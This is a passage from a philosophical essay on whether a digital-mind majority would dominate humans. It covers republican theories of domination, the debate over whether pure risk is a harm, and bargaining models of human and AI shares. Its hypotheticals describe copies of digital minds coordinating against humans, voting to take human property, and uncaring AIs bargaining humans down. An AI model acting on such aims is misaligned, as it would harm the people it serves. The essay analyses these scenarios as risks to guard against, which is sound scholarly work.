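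They use this to split Simpson's reformed village into two versions. In one, the villagers all reject caste and all believe that the others do. A villager who privately came to accept caste again would expect no help in enforcing it and would do nothing, even if everyone else had privately come to accept it too, so the Dalit is free. In the other version, everybody assumes that a typical villager would join in enforcing caste rules, but the people at the well today happen to have given them up. If these people wanted to attack the Dalit, each would expect the others to help, so they dominate him even though every one of them wishes him well.

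This is a good reply to the claim that domination is everywhere, but Simpson is still partly right. The Dalit in the first village is safe because the villagers rightly believe that their neighbours have decent values, and nothing outside the village restrains them. So his freedom does depend on other people's virtue, as Simpson says, though that doesn't make it any less real.

It also follows that one kind master always dominates his slave, while a thousand kind villagers who trust each other's kindness might not dominate anyone. This is because the master could ruin the slave just by changing his mind, whereas the villagers would all have to change their minds and then learn that the others had too. Digital minds might do both much more easily.

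### Copies and strangers

Lovett and Pettit wrote about humans, so applying their conditions to digital minds is an extrapolation. The result depends heavily on how alike the minds are and how well they communicate.

Exact copies might meet the conditions easily. A villager who turns against the Dalit has no reason to think that others have done the same, but if a copy turned against humans because of an argument or software update that had reached every copy, it would have an excellent reason to think the others had turned too. It could also expect them to arrive at the same plan, since they would have the same mind and be in much the same situation.

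Copies that had led separate lives would be less predictable to each other, but they could still talk. At a thousand times human speed, they could fit a week of meetings into ten minutes. Humans would gain little from such a team being only nearly capable, because they would have no time to react when it became capable.

This complicates the proposal to create a supermajority of digital minds that want to protect human property. Minds that shared this aim, and knew that they shared it, could coordinate well to defend that property. A single defector would find no allies, just as someone who tries to raise a mob finds none in Lovett and Pettit's healthy democracy. But this protection depends on minds changing one at a time. If the same flaw or update changed them all at once, they could coordinate to act against the people they had been protecting.

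Digital minds might also struggle to coordinate against humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that some would differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Such minds could misread each other's intentions, and competitors might gain by exposing a rival's plot. Ingham and Lovett make a similar point about firms in a competitive market, which could harm a customer if they all cut output. No firm will do so alone, because none expects the others to follow. Ingham and Lovett think laws against price-fixing matter because they keep firms from coordinating. By the same reasoning, digital sellers who competed with each other wouldn't dominate human buyers even if they supplied everything humans bought.

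Variety among digital minds protects humans less than it seems to, because a hostile group wouldn't need to be large. A clan of copies that owned only 1% of the economy in the running example would have a hundred times as much as all humans together. Other digital minds wouldn't have to join it. In the segregated café, the first customer to object has power partly because the other customers are known to be unwilling to intervene. If the other 99% of the digital economy was known not to care what happened to humans, the clan could be a capable team even if almost no other digital mind was hostile.

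Humans would then need enough other digital minds to be ready to intervene, and potential attackers to know this. Social norms might achieve some of this. Pettit thinks the prospect of being slighted or ostracised can keep richer people from using some of their powers over others. Simpson is more doubtful, because disapproval stops only some theft, and material penalties depend on someone's willingness to impose them. He allows that machines might one day protect people without depending on anyone's will, but a digital mind with aims of its own wouldn't be that kind of machine.

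### A majority with votes

Elections would settle most of these uncertainties. Voters don't have to ask each other privately what they want, because the count reveals it, and a legislature gives them a permanent way to act on it. Lovett and Pettit treat citizens who campaign and vote as an actual team, and the state as a group agent, meaning one organised well enough to pursue lasting purposes. It seems to follow that if digital minds had a large majority of the votes and no constitution limited them, they could do anything to humans that legislation can do. They would have this power from the first election, even if none of them had thought of using it.

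Because legislation covers transfer payments and property, a majority could tax large human estates, stop paying human pensions, or pass a law that nobody may own land without using it as productively as a digital firm would. All of this would be legal, and courts and police would enforce the new rules against the old owners. Low taxes today would not guarantee low taxes later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* cites Joseph Priestley, who in 1769 described the American colonists as living in servitude under light British rule, because a power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

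Digital minds that already owned nearly everything would gain little by taking what humans had left, but a law could still ruin humans by accident. For example, a land tax designed for digital firms might be trivial to nearly everyone who voted for it and still bankrupt human homeowners.

Humans wouldn't necessarily lose every vote. Suppose that eight billion humans vote as a bloc alongside about eighty trillion digital minds, which keeps humans at one voter in ten thousand. If each digital mind in effect tosses a fair coin, the digital votes for and against will typically differ by about

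$$\sqrt{8\times10^{13}} \approx 9 \text{ million}.$$

Eight billion human votes would then decide almost every question. But if the digital minds vote in clans of $m$ identical copies, and a single coin toss decides each clan's vote, the typical gap between the digital votes on each side grows to $\sqrt{8\times10^{13}\,m}$.

| Copies in each clan | Typical gap between digital votes for and against | Questions that humans would decide |
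|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 million | practically all |
| 1 million | 9 billion | about 63% |
| 1 billion | 280 billion | about 2% |

The similarity of digital voters could matter as much as their number. Limits on votes for copies might therefore help, though a digital majority might repeal them.

Modelling digital minds' votes as coin tosses is reasonable only for questions on which they have no common interest. Digital minds might well lean one way on whether to tax humans, and a split of 50.01% to 49.99% among them would be enough to outvote every human on Earth. Humans could still gain some protection on questions that unite digital minds by trading their votes on questions that divide them. Experiments on bargaining under majority rule are relevant to whether a weak party can make such deals.

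James Madison, a leading framer of the American constitution, worried about majorities that would use their votes in this way. He called majority rule "the vital principle of republican government" (quoted in Wodak, *Which Majority Should Rule?*), but in the tenth *Federalist* paper (1787) he feared that a majority might cancel debts or divide up property. He thought a large republic would be safer than a small one because it would contain so many interests that a majority would seldom share a motive to violate other people's rights. Those who did share one would find it harder to discover their own strength and act in unison.

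That last difficulty closely resembles Lovett and Pettit's conditions of awareness and strategy. Distance helped create the difficulty in 1787, but it would do little to separate digital minds that could exchange messages almost instantly. Variety of interests, as in Madison's remedy, might still protect humans if digital minds disagreed about things that mattered more to them than the difference between themselves and humans, but it would fail if that difference became the main division in politics.

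Humans would then be what the philosopher Thomas Christiano calls a persistent minority, a group that always or almost always loses. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that democracy has authority because it publicly treats citizens as equals, and that this authority weakens when the same people lose every time. He distinguishes being a persistent minority from being oppressed by a hostile majority. A majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well and repeatedly fail, because the two disagree about what good treatment is. The minority never gets to correct the majority's mistakes or to shape a common world in which it feels at home. For example, digital minds could give humans excellent medical care and large pensions while rebuilding every city to suit their own preferences.

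This complaint differs from Pettit's because it concerns what happens in the votes humans lose, as well as what the majority could do to them. It is also weaker if the majority lets humans run their own towns, since humans would then win many of the votes that shape their surroundings.

Ingham and Lovett don't claim to have solved the problem of majorities. When citizens control their officials, some of the officials' discretion passes to popular majorities. If officials don't decide whether to outlaw gambling, the people must. Ingham and Lovett mention two possible responses. Republicans could concede that any such discretion involves some domination, and try to balance that domination against the benefits of flexible government. Or they could argue that under the right conditions a people that governs itself doesn't dominate its own members.

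Pettit supports the second response with a story about Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice. When Bob refuses to hand it over at once, he is following her instructions, so he doesn't dominate her. The comparison is weak for a persistent minority, because humans with one vote in ten thousand would be more like someone whose neighbours had told Bob to keep the key. An equal say doesn't give such a minority control. Simpson points out that a man attacked by his own gang has no control over the attack, even if he had as much influence over the gang's decisions as any other member.

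Whether fixed rules could prevent domination depends on what counts as control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two republican views. On the democratic view, people subject to a power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. On the procedural view, rules that everyone knows about are enough if they are effective and remain so when circumstances change. Suppose a constitution forbade taking humans' property and the digital majority couldn't amend it. On the procedural view, humans wouldn't be dominated as property owners even if they had no vote. On the democratic view, they would also need a share of control over how the state used its remaining powers.

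Such a constitution would still have to be fair to the majority. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, a 2025 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, supports protecting minority rights but warns against special protections for powerful minorities, which may have eased past transitions to democracy but can now distort it. Humans might be a powerful minority at first and a vulnerable one later. When they first gave digital minds the vote, they would own nearly everything, and a permanent guarantee of their property would look like the protections old elites demanded in exchange for sharing power. Once their share had fallen to 0.01%, the same guarantee might be all that stopped the majority from taking their homes.

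## Whether exposure is itself a harm

According to premise 3, living at the mercy of a digital majority is bad for humans even if it never takes anything. Philosophers have long debated the closely related question of whether a pure risk can harm the person who bears it. Their examples mostly involve guns and drunk drivers, so it helps to restate the question for the running example.

### A quiet century

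Suppose that humans have a hundred times their old holdings and face a 0.1% chance each year of losing everything. The chance that this happens within a century is

$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\%.$$

Their expected holdings at the end of the century are then about ninety times what they owned before the digital economy grew. Anyone who cared only about expected wealth would accept this.

Herington distinguishes between judging such a life in advance (ex ante) and in hindsight (ex post). In advance, the risk counts against the life because of what might happen, while in hindsight people can ask whether it actually went worse. Almost everyone agrees that humans have reason to prefer the same wealth without the risk. They disagree about how to judge, in hindsight, the most likely outcome, a century in which nobody takes anything.

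Much of the debate uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests. These include "welfare interests", such as health and freedom from coercion, which people need whatever else they want from life. Under this definition, people who argue that pure risk is a harm have to identify an interest that risk sets back even when it leads to no loss.

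### Wanting to be safe

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that exposure to risk is a harm because people prefer not to be at risk, and thwarting a preference makes the person who has it worse off. Herington notes that few people regret buying insurance they turned out not to need, which suggests that they wanted safety as well as a good outcome. On this view, humans who would prefer not to face expropriation are harmed by the risk of it even in years when nothing is taken from them.

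Finkelstein defines a risk as a frequency, so a driver has a 1% risk of crashing if 1% of relevantly similar drivers crash. This definition works badly for a digital majority because none has ever existed, so there are no similar cases to count. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, thinks that such frequencies have no moral significance. He argues that regulators should stop using them to set priorities, and that the law shouldn't punish people for imposing such risks if punishment requires harm.

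Finkelstein's view also depends on which preferences count. Someone who wants a glass of wine because he thinks it is chardonnay doesn't benefit from getting it if it is awful sherry, so many philosophers count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. But a fully informed person would know that the century would be quiet, and so would have no reason to want the risk removed. Herington thinks this is a serious problem for the view. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, disagrees, because a person could know everything relevant at the start of the century without knowing how it ends. That person would know what digital minds wanted and how weak the law was, and would still wish that humans were safer.

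Bowen rejects the view for another reason. In his example, Dan hopes for snow because he wants to ski. It snows, but he never goes skiing, so the snow did him no good. Bowen thinks people likewise want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid what it might lead to. If nothing bad happens, they have what they really wanted. He supports this with the case of Bloggs, who would receive so much compensation for a certain injury that she doesn't care whether she suffers it. Bowen thinks it would be very odd for Bloggs to still want not to be at risk of the injury if the risk caused her no anxiety.

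It would be less odd if the risk came from someone else's power over her. Even if an insurer promised to replace everything humans lost in a seizure, some people would hate keeping their homes only as long as the majority allowed it, and fear of poverty wouldn't be the reason. Bowen accepts that people may have desires like this. But he replies that many people don't, and it still matters morally whether others put them at risk, so these desires can't be what makes risk matter. That is a good objection to a general theory of risk, but it is weaker against premise 3, which concerns one kind of exposure. Many humans under a digital majority might care about independence for its own sake.

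Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, also defends the desire-based account, while admitting that it is widely unpopular. On that account, exposure would harm only those humans who wanted not to be exposed.

### Safe options and hostile aims

John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, argues that imposing a risk on people harms them by taking away safe options. He compares it to laying a trap on a path. Even if nobody steps on the trap, walkers can no longer use the path safely. He follows Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, on which people need an adequate range of acceptable options to shape their own lives.

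A trap, though, makes only one path unsafe. If the risk of expropriation is 0.1% a year whatever humans do, it makes every long-term plan slightly less safe without closing off any of them, and a hundredfold gain in wealth opens up many new ones. The comparison with a trap works better if the majority is more likely to expropriate humans who criticise it, sue it or compete with it. Those options would then be unsafe even for people who hadn't noticed the danger. So on Oberdiek's view, what would trigger a seizure may matter as much as its probability.

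The account also has trouble with victims who have few options to lose. In Bowen's main case, a woman called Shooter plays one round of Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, Target. The gun doesn't fire, and Target wakes up able to do everything she could before. *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani 2017) describes someone who fires at a patient in a coma. Neither act seems any less serious than endangering someone who is awake and making plans.

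Placani thinks that a person who tries to hurt someone treats the victim as a target, which sets back the victim's interest in being treated with respect even if the attempt fails and the victim never finds out. She limits the argument to people who raise a risk in order to bring about the harm. She says recklessness or negligence might set back the same interest, but she doesn't try to say when. Her argument would therefore cover a clan of digital minds that tried to seize human property and failed, but it gives no reason to think that digital minds harm humans just by becoming rich.

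Bowen thinks Placani has the explanation backwards. Shooter's act is disrespectful because Shooter has a duty not to endanger Target, so the disrespect can't explain why endangering Target matters in the first place. If he is right, the failed clan would have wronged humans, but the wrong wouldn't show that it had made their lives worse.

### Whether a probability can interfere with anyone

A more basic objection is that risks aren't the kind of thing that can set back an interest. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), calls this the interference objection. In one of his cases, Beth points a revolver at Adam, who doesn't notice. She reasonably believes that one of the six chambers holds a live round, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. If a risk consists of someone's reasonable beliefs, Adam faced a one-in-six risk of being shot. Beth still wronged Adam, but Rowe argues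 that this risk existed only in her mind, where it couldn't affect his interests.

Rowe asks when the harm would begin if risks were instead objective facts about the world. He imagines that Beth aims a gun at Adam and connects it to a lottery machine with twenty balls, so that the gun will fire if the machine draws ball 13. There is no risk before she switches the machine on, or after it has drawn a ball and the matter is settled, so any harm must occur while the balls are tumbling. But suppose a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work, can see that ball 13 won't come up. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to stop the machine. Rowe concludes that the tumbling balls do Adam no more harm than an empty gun.

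In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* (2024), Stefánsson answers both points by changing the account of probability. He takes an objective probability to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed about the relevant facts as anyone could be. A risk then depends on facts outside anyone's mind, much as temperature does, and a high temperature can make running unsafe even if the runner doesn't know about it. On this account, Beth starts to harm Adam when she presses the start button. If perfect prediction is possible and ball 13 won't come up, the ideal reasoner would give it a probability of zero. Adam would then face no risk, so his case can't show that risks are harmless.

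This is a good reply to Rowe, and it suits the running example better than frequencies do. A 0.1% chance of expropriation would sum up facts about what digital minds want, how easily they could act together and what the law would do to stop them. But the reply awkwardly implies that if a perfect predictor could have foreseen the quiet century, the humans who lived through it were never at risk, and so were never harmed by risk. Stefánsson also assumes that people have an interest in safety itself. Someone who thinks Adam's only interest is in not being shot can accept Stefánsson's account of probability and still deny that the machine harmed him.

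### Two victims and one electric shock

Bowen argues against counting being at risk as a harm, whichever interest the risk supposedly sets back. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 50% chance of electrocution and another to a 25% chance, and both receive the shock. If being at risk is a harm that grows with the risk, the first person has suffered more harm in total. Bowen finds this implausible, because both suffered the same shock. It seems even less plausible when the danger comes from lightning.

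Finkelstein suggests that the harm of the shock absorbs the harm of the risk. Bowen tests this by supposing that the shock is a harm of 100 and that each risk is a harm equal to its probability times 100.

| | 50% risk | 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if no shock comes | 50 | 25 |
| Total harm with a shock, if the harms add up | 150 | 125 |
| Total harm with a shock, if it absorbs the risk | 100 | 100 |
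| Extra harm the shock does, if it absorbs the risk | 50 | 75 |

Absorption makes the totals equal, but it also implies that the same shock does more harm to the person who was less likely to receive it. Bowen sees no principled reason why the harm of a risk would disappear when the risked outcome occurs.

This is a strong argument against treating a risk as a fraction of the harm it threatens, but a weaker one against someone who thinks safety is a good that people enjoy over time. Suppose two towns have everything seized in the same year. One had lived for decades at the mercy of a hostile neighbour, while the other had solid protection until the law suddenly collapsed. It isn't absurd to think that the people of the unprotected town had worse lives before the seizure, even though both towns lost the same amount.

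That judgement is hard to trust, however, because it is difficult to imagine decades of danger without also imagining fear. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, rejects the claim that risk is itself a loss of well-being, but accepts that in a narrow range of cases it has harmful effects, such as distress. Some of these effects are economic. ISRF's *Living in Anticipation* (2022) describes insecure people who pay an unfair price now to protect their future well-being. Humans might do the same by spending part of their hundredfold gain on lawyers, hiding places and the goodwill of powerful digital minds. That would be a harm even if the danger never materialised, but it would be an effect of the risk rather than the risk itself, and field studies would be needed to measure it.

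### Security as a good in its own right

Other philosophers start from security instead of risk. In *Basic Rights* (1980), Henry Shue argued that people have a right to something only if society guarantees it against the standard threats. Never having been robbed isn't enough, since it may just be luck. Shue counted physical security and subsistence as basic rights because people can't properly enjoy any other right without them. On this view, if the majority could take humans' property at will, humans have no right to it in the full sense, however long they keep it.

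Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit make a similar point in *Disadvantage* (2007). They describe well-being in terms of functionings, meaning things people do or are, such as being healthy or having a home, and in their view what matters is a genuine opportunity for secure functionings. If two tenants live in identical flats but a landlord could evict only one of them next month, that tenant is worse off. Wolfendale's *Moral Security* (2017) extends the idea beyond physical safety. Because people think of themselves as existing over time, they need some assurance that the basic structure of their lives won't suddenly vanish.

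In *Security, Knowledge and Well-being* (2011), Stephen John offers a reason why this might be part of well-being. People have an interest in being able to make reasonable plans. On his view, a plan is reasonable only if its assumptions are likely to be true, and every plan assumes that the planner will keep meeting her vital needs. Herington replies with the case of Ava, who has a heart defect, and Dina, who wrongly believes she has the same defect. Both expect to die soon, so neither plans more than a year or two ahead, and Dina's good health doesn't help her plan. Bao, who has the defect but doesn't know it, plans as well as anyone. The ability to plan therefore seems to depend on what people believe about their health rather than on their actual health.

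Someone who lowers the value of human wealth by 9.5% because of the chance of losing it, and then lowers it again because it is insecure, may be counting the same loss twice. One way to check is to compare the running example with a guaranteed ninetyfold gain, which has about the same expected holdings. Most people would surely choose the guarantee, but diminishing marginal utility would lead them to do so even if they didn't value security for its own sake. Ruling out this explanation requires shrinking the guaranteed gain until the two prospects offer the same expected well-being. If people felt equally safe in both cases and the secure life still seemed better, security would count for something beyond expected loss.

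Shue's argument passes this check, but mainly because it concerns what people can demand of their society. It doesn't follow that their lives go worse when society fails to provide it. Wolff and de-Shalit's view is harder to classify. If a government wants to know who is disadvantaged today, before anyone knows who will lose a home, it makes sense to count insecurity as a disadvantage. Herington cites their work for this kind of ex ante judgement. Counting insecurity this way avoids double counting as long as it stands in for the expected loss and isn't added to it. But then insecurity gives no reason to think that a century in which the feared losses never happened went badly.

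Pettit's work suggests a better way to support premise 3. As Herington reports, Pettit thinks some goods depend on how other people would behave if things were different. A friend who would abandon you if you became poor isn't a friend now, even if you are certain to stay rich. Respect is another such good, because it requires that others would leave a person alone even if they came to like her less. Humans who keep their homes only because digital minds currently like them would lack this good.

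Rowe's objection doesn't apply here, because the missing good isn't a probability. Counting this good also doesn't count expected loss twice. In the earlier comparison between a kindly majority and entrenched laws, the risk of seizure was the same, but humans might receive this kind of respect only under the laws. Herington accepts that goods like these may contribute directly to well-being, though he denies that this makes safety in general part of well-being.

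Still, friendship is a far clearer case than the respect of strangers. A person whose friends secretly despise her seems to have a worse life than she thinks. It is less obvious that someone who never meets a digital mind has a worse life because a distant majority could have turned against her and didn't. Philosophers who think well-being consists only of pleasant experiences would reject both judgements. This version of premise 3 therefore requires two controversial claims: that some things are good for people whether or not they notice them, and that secure respect from those with power is one of them.

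### Harmed in one respect, better off overall

Even if exposure is a harm, the humans in the running example also gain enormously. On the definition Bowen uses, an event harms people only if it leaves them worse off overall than they would have been without it. By that standard, the growth of the digital economy doesn't harm humans who get rich and live through a quiet century, unless the bad effects of exposure outweigh the benefits.

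Premise 3 requires only a harm in some respect. Placani borrows an example from Feinberg in which someone breaks a promise and the person it was made to happens to end up better off. She has still suffered a setback, because she had an interest in being able to settle part of her own future. Humans who had relied on a constitutional promise about their property could suffer the same kind of setback if the majority cancelled the promise and paid them double.

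Whether the gain outweighs the exposure depends on well-being rather than on wealth. Let $G$ be how much better a person's life is with a hundred times her old holdings, and let $L$ be how much worse it would be if she lost everything, both measured from where she started. Assuming that she faced no such risk before, her expected gain at the end of the century is

$$0.905\,G-0.095\,L,$$

which is positive as long as $L$ is less than about 9.5 times $G$. For someone who lived on two dollars a day and now has two hundred, $G$ is huge and the bargain is probably good. For someone who was already rich, $G$ may be small, particularly on the ceiling view that Shulman favours. If losing everything meant starvation, $L$ could easily be more than ten times as large. So the ninetyfold figure makes the exposure look more harmless than it is, and rich people could reasonably refuse a bargain that poor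 people should accept.

Some philosophers wouldn't simply weigh the benefits against the risk. Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits, because harm threatens people's autonomy. If so, extra luxuries might not justify even a modest risk of destitution. Wolff and de-Shalit regard disadvantage as "plural", as Berges (2006) puts it in *Interview with Jonathan Wolff*, which suggests that more of one good, such as wealth, may not make up for the loss of another, such as security, especially if the majority can take the wealth away.

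The comparison also changes if humans could have had the wealth without the exposure. Suppose an effective constitutional guarantee would have reduced the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.01% and cost almost nothing. The chance of losing everything within a century would have fallen from 9.5% to about 1%. Compared with having no digital economy, humans may be much better off. Compared with a digital economy that included the guarantee, they bear an extra risk and get nothing in return. The benefits of the economy's growth don't excuse the failure to protect humans within it, because the growth and the failure are separate events.

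### When others grow stronger

If humans in the running example become more exposed, it is only because digital minds become more powerful. People are often harmed when nothing about them has changed. A house becomes less safe when the river beside it rises, and a small country can become less secure when its neighbour builds an army. But adults also become relatively shorter as other people's children grow up, and this isn't bad for them because nothing important depends on it. A falling human share is bad for humans only if something important, such as their protection against seizure, depends on it.

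The answer also depends on what the present is compared with. *What it means for an event to harm* contrasts two accounts. On the counterfactual account, an event harms people if they would have been better off without it. On the causal account, it harms them if it causes them to be worse off, and one version compares their position with how things were before. Suppose that human governments had posed a 0.2% yearly risk of ruin before the digital majority replaced them. The risk over a century would have been about 18%, and the change to 0.1% a year would have nearly halved it. If those governments would otherwise have reformed and cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, the change would have left humans safer than before but less safe than they would have been without it.

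Bowen notes that a falling tree can harm a person, so exposure could harm humans without anyone having harmed them. But if premise 3 is also supposed to support a complaint, someone has to be responsible, and it is hard to say who. Humans would be almost equally exposed if any one digital mind had stayed poor, and each might truthfully plead that it only sold useful things to willing buyers. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, observes that many philosophers believe people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that attempts to state this right run into notorious puzzles. A right against every action that slightly raised someone's risk would forbid most of ordinary life, including building a successful business.

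Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, offer a narrower test based on Pettit's theory. They discuss residents of Chandler, Arizona, who attacked self-driving cars that a company was testing on their streets. One couple, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part. For Maheshwari and Nyholm, the residents were wronged because the company could decide, at will and with impunity, how safe their streets would be. They call domination a moral harm, by which they mean a bad relation between people, and their argument doesn't require that domination lower anyone's well-being.

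Under this test, a digital mind that had merely prospered among millions of others would usually not be at fault, since it couldn't decide on its own how safe humans were. An organised digital state that could choose the level of risk would be more likely to be at fault. Humans might share the blame if they had created the minds, or given them the vote, without securing protections while these were still easy to get. But once the majority could protect human property with little sacrifice, it would be responsible for any exposure it knowingly left in place, even if no digital mind had ever set out to gain power over anyone.

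## What bargaining models say about share and leverage

A digital majority could have a duty to protect human property and still gain nothing by doing so. Hume considered a similar imbalance, with humans as the strong party, in *Of Justice*, a chapter of his 1751 enquiry into morals. He imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind ever to resist or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought that humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice, and that the creatures could own nothing, with human "permission" being "the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

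Hume explains property by its usefulness. People leave each other's goods alone because each gains from the others' restraint, but they gain nothing in this way from creatures that can't retaliate. He thought humans were plainly in this position with animals. He added that a sense of superiority had tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in the same position with the people they called Indians, and to drop every restraint of justice. He thought men acting together were strong enough to deny women all property, as they did in many nations, but that women could usually break up this alliance and share in men's rights. A weak group may therefore do well if it can divide the strong one.

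Hume says that a society requires some equality among its members. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, takes this to mean equality in the power to make others feel one's resentment, so the condition concerns leverage rather than share. By this standard, a species with few possessions could have property rights if it had a dangerous sting, but Hume's creatures, who lack this power, would have none even if they occupied half the world.

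David Gauthier's *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979) took up John Rawls's suggestion that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice. In his later book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), moral rules are the terms that rational, self-interested people would accept in a bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes the danger that such a bargain would give, in Rawls's words, "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier tried to avoid this with a proviso that nobody may enter the bargain with gains that came from making others worse off. The proviso doesn't help people who have nothing to offer, because on a theory like his it is irrational to treat the truly powerless as equals when nobody gains from it.

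Defenders of such theories have looked for ways to include the powerless. One is insurance. Everyone might agree to protect disabled people in case they become disabled themselves, but digital minds would not have this reason to protect humans, because they can't become human. Another is protection through a third party. For example, Bob might deal with Jane only if she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko, who could not bargain for himself. Similarly, a digital mind that was fond of humans could refuse to trade with any digital mind that robbed them. This might protect humans well, but only while such digital minds stayed fond of them and had something that other digital minds needed.

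### Splitting the gains from agreement

Bargaining theory makes Hume's point more precise. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties who can gain from an agreement will choose the one that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Suppose that humans and an AI are dividing $T$ units, and would get $d_H$ and $d_A$ without an agreement. Humans then receive

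$$h=d_H+\tfrac12\,(T-d_H-d_A),$$

which is what they would have had anyway plus half of whatever the agreement adds. In the following cases, humans had 30 units before AI existed.

| Situation | Total to divide | AI without a deal | Humans without a deal | Humans with a deal | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI economy | 100 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40% |
| Large AI economy | 1,000 | 950 | 30 | 40 | 4% |
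| Large AI economy, and a breakdown would ruin humans | 1,000 | 950 | 0 | 25 | 2.5% |
| The same, but humans could do 20 units of damage | 1,000 | 930 | 0 | 35 | 3.5% |

Between the first two rows, the human share falls tenfold, but humans lose nothing because their cooperation still adds 20 units and they still get half of it. The danger appears in the third row, where the total is unchanged but a breakdown would leave humans with nothing, so they accept 25 units, less than they had before AI. Nobody has used force, and both sides prefer this deal to none. In the last row, humans can do a little damage, and this raises their payoff above what they had before AI.

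Gauthier's bargaining rule compares each side's concession with the most it could hope for, and it splits the gains the same way in these simple cases. But his proviso rules out bargaining from the third row, where the AI profits from being able to ruin humans. Humans would bargain as though they kept their 30 units, and would get 40. The usual defence of the proviso is that people won't willingly keep an agreement that began in coercion, but an AI that could produce 950 units alone might not care whether humans were willing.

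### Mohseni's model

In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. In most of the model, all AI systems count as a single party, so it better fits a digital majority that acts together than one made up of rivals.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$ | Human share of resources; the AI has $1-x$ |
| $s$ | Productivity of resources in human hands |
| $\kappa$ | AI capability: how much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources |
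| $\theta$ | AI independence: the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help |
| $\bar{x}$ | Share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure |
| $p$ | AI bargaining power, such as patience or speed of action, from 0 to 1 |
| $\delta$ | Fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| $\gamma$ | AI output that humans can destroy if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
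| $\alpha$ | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to the human payoff, from 0 to 1 |

The AI achieves $\kappa(1-x)$ of its goal if the human share $x$ is at least $\bar{x}$, and only $\theta\kappa(1-x)$ if it is smaller. Its total payoff is a weighted average, with weight $1-\alpha$ on this output and $\alpha$ on the human payoff. The two sides reach the agreement that maximises a weighted Nash product, in which the AI's gain has weight $p$ and the human gain has weight $1-p$.

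For calculations, Mohseni sets the human payoff at

$$u_H(x)=1-e^{-sx}.$$

Before AI, humans had everything and $s$ was 1, so their payoff was $b_H=1-e^{-1}\approx0.632$. The share $x_h$ that restores this payoff satisfies

$$1-e^{-s x_h}=1-e^{-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s x_h=1\quad\text{and}\quad x_h=\frac1s.$$

In the running example $s$ is 1,000,000, so $x_h$ is a millionth. If humans have a hundred times that, their payoff is far too close to the maximum of 1 for anyone to notice the difference, so the formula builds in something like the ceiling view that Shulman favours.

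### What exchange can secure

An AI with $\alpha=0$ gives humans resources only to keep them cooperating or to avoid a fight. Suppose that humans can't damage it. Alone, it achieves $\theta\kappa$. With human help it achieves $\kappa(1-x)$, which is better only if $x$ is less than $1-\theta$. Humans are better off than before AI only if $x$ is more than $x_h$, and they can help only if $x$ is at least $\bar{x}$. A deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other is therefore possible only if

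$$\theta<1-\max(\bar{x},x_h).$$

Capability doesn't appear in this condition because it multiplies the AI's output equally with and without humans. In the running example, if $\bar{x}$ is small, human cooperation has to add more than a millionth of the AI's output, and a millionth of the new economy is as large as the entire old economy. For the AI to leave humans their full 0.01%, human cooperation would have to be worth a hundred times as much as the old economy.

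The economics writer Noah Smith argues that humans may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because AI will be in limited supply and more valuable in other uses than in some of the work humans do. Mohseni agrees that this would keep $\theta$ below 1, but humans must also add more than they need to receive. Competition among AIs for human partners can raise the human share, but only to $1-\theta$, at which point the winning bidder gains nothing.

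Even if a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. As $p$ approaches 1, their payoff falls to the larger of their disagreement payoff, $(1-\delta)b_H$, and the payoff from $\bar{x}$, the smallest share that keeps them useful. Suppose the AI depends on humans completely ($\theta=0$), a ten-millionth of all resources would keep them working, and a breakdown would halve their old payoff. The AI then gives them just enough to match their disagreement payoff, which leaves them with about 38% of the living standard they had before AI, even though the AI could achieve nothing without them.

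That result requires $\bar{x}$ to be smaller than $x_h$, which means that people would have to keep working, and their institutions running, on less than humans had before AI. This is plausible for bare labour but less so for universities, laboratories or anything else that needs comfortable and educated people. If sustaining the people and institutions the AI needed took 0.01% of all resources, humans would get their hundredfold fortune however hard the AI bargained.

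Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3% of them, but an uncaring AI agreed to such a deal in only 36.8%. Mohseni attributes the difference to AI bargaining power. The percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities, but comparing them shows how much of the danger comes from bargaining power rather than from humans being useless.

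An AI that needs nothing from humans ($\theta=1$) may still want to avoid a fight. There is a deal that it prefers to fighting, and that leaves humans above their old level, exactly when $\gamma$, the share of its output that humans could destroy, exceeds $x_h$, the share that humans need to match their old level. In the running example, $x_h$ is a millionth. If humans' means of defence grew in line with their holdings, $\gamma$ might be about 0.01%, a hundred times what is needed, because the share that humans need has shrunk even more than their capacity to do damage has shrunk relative to the AI's output.

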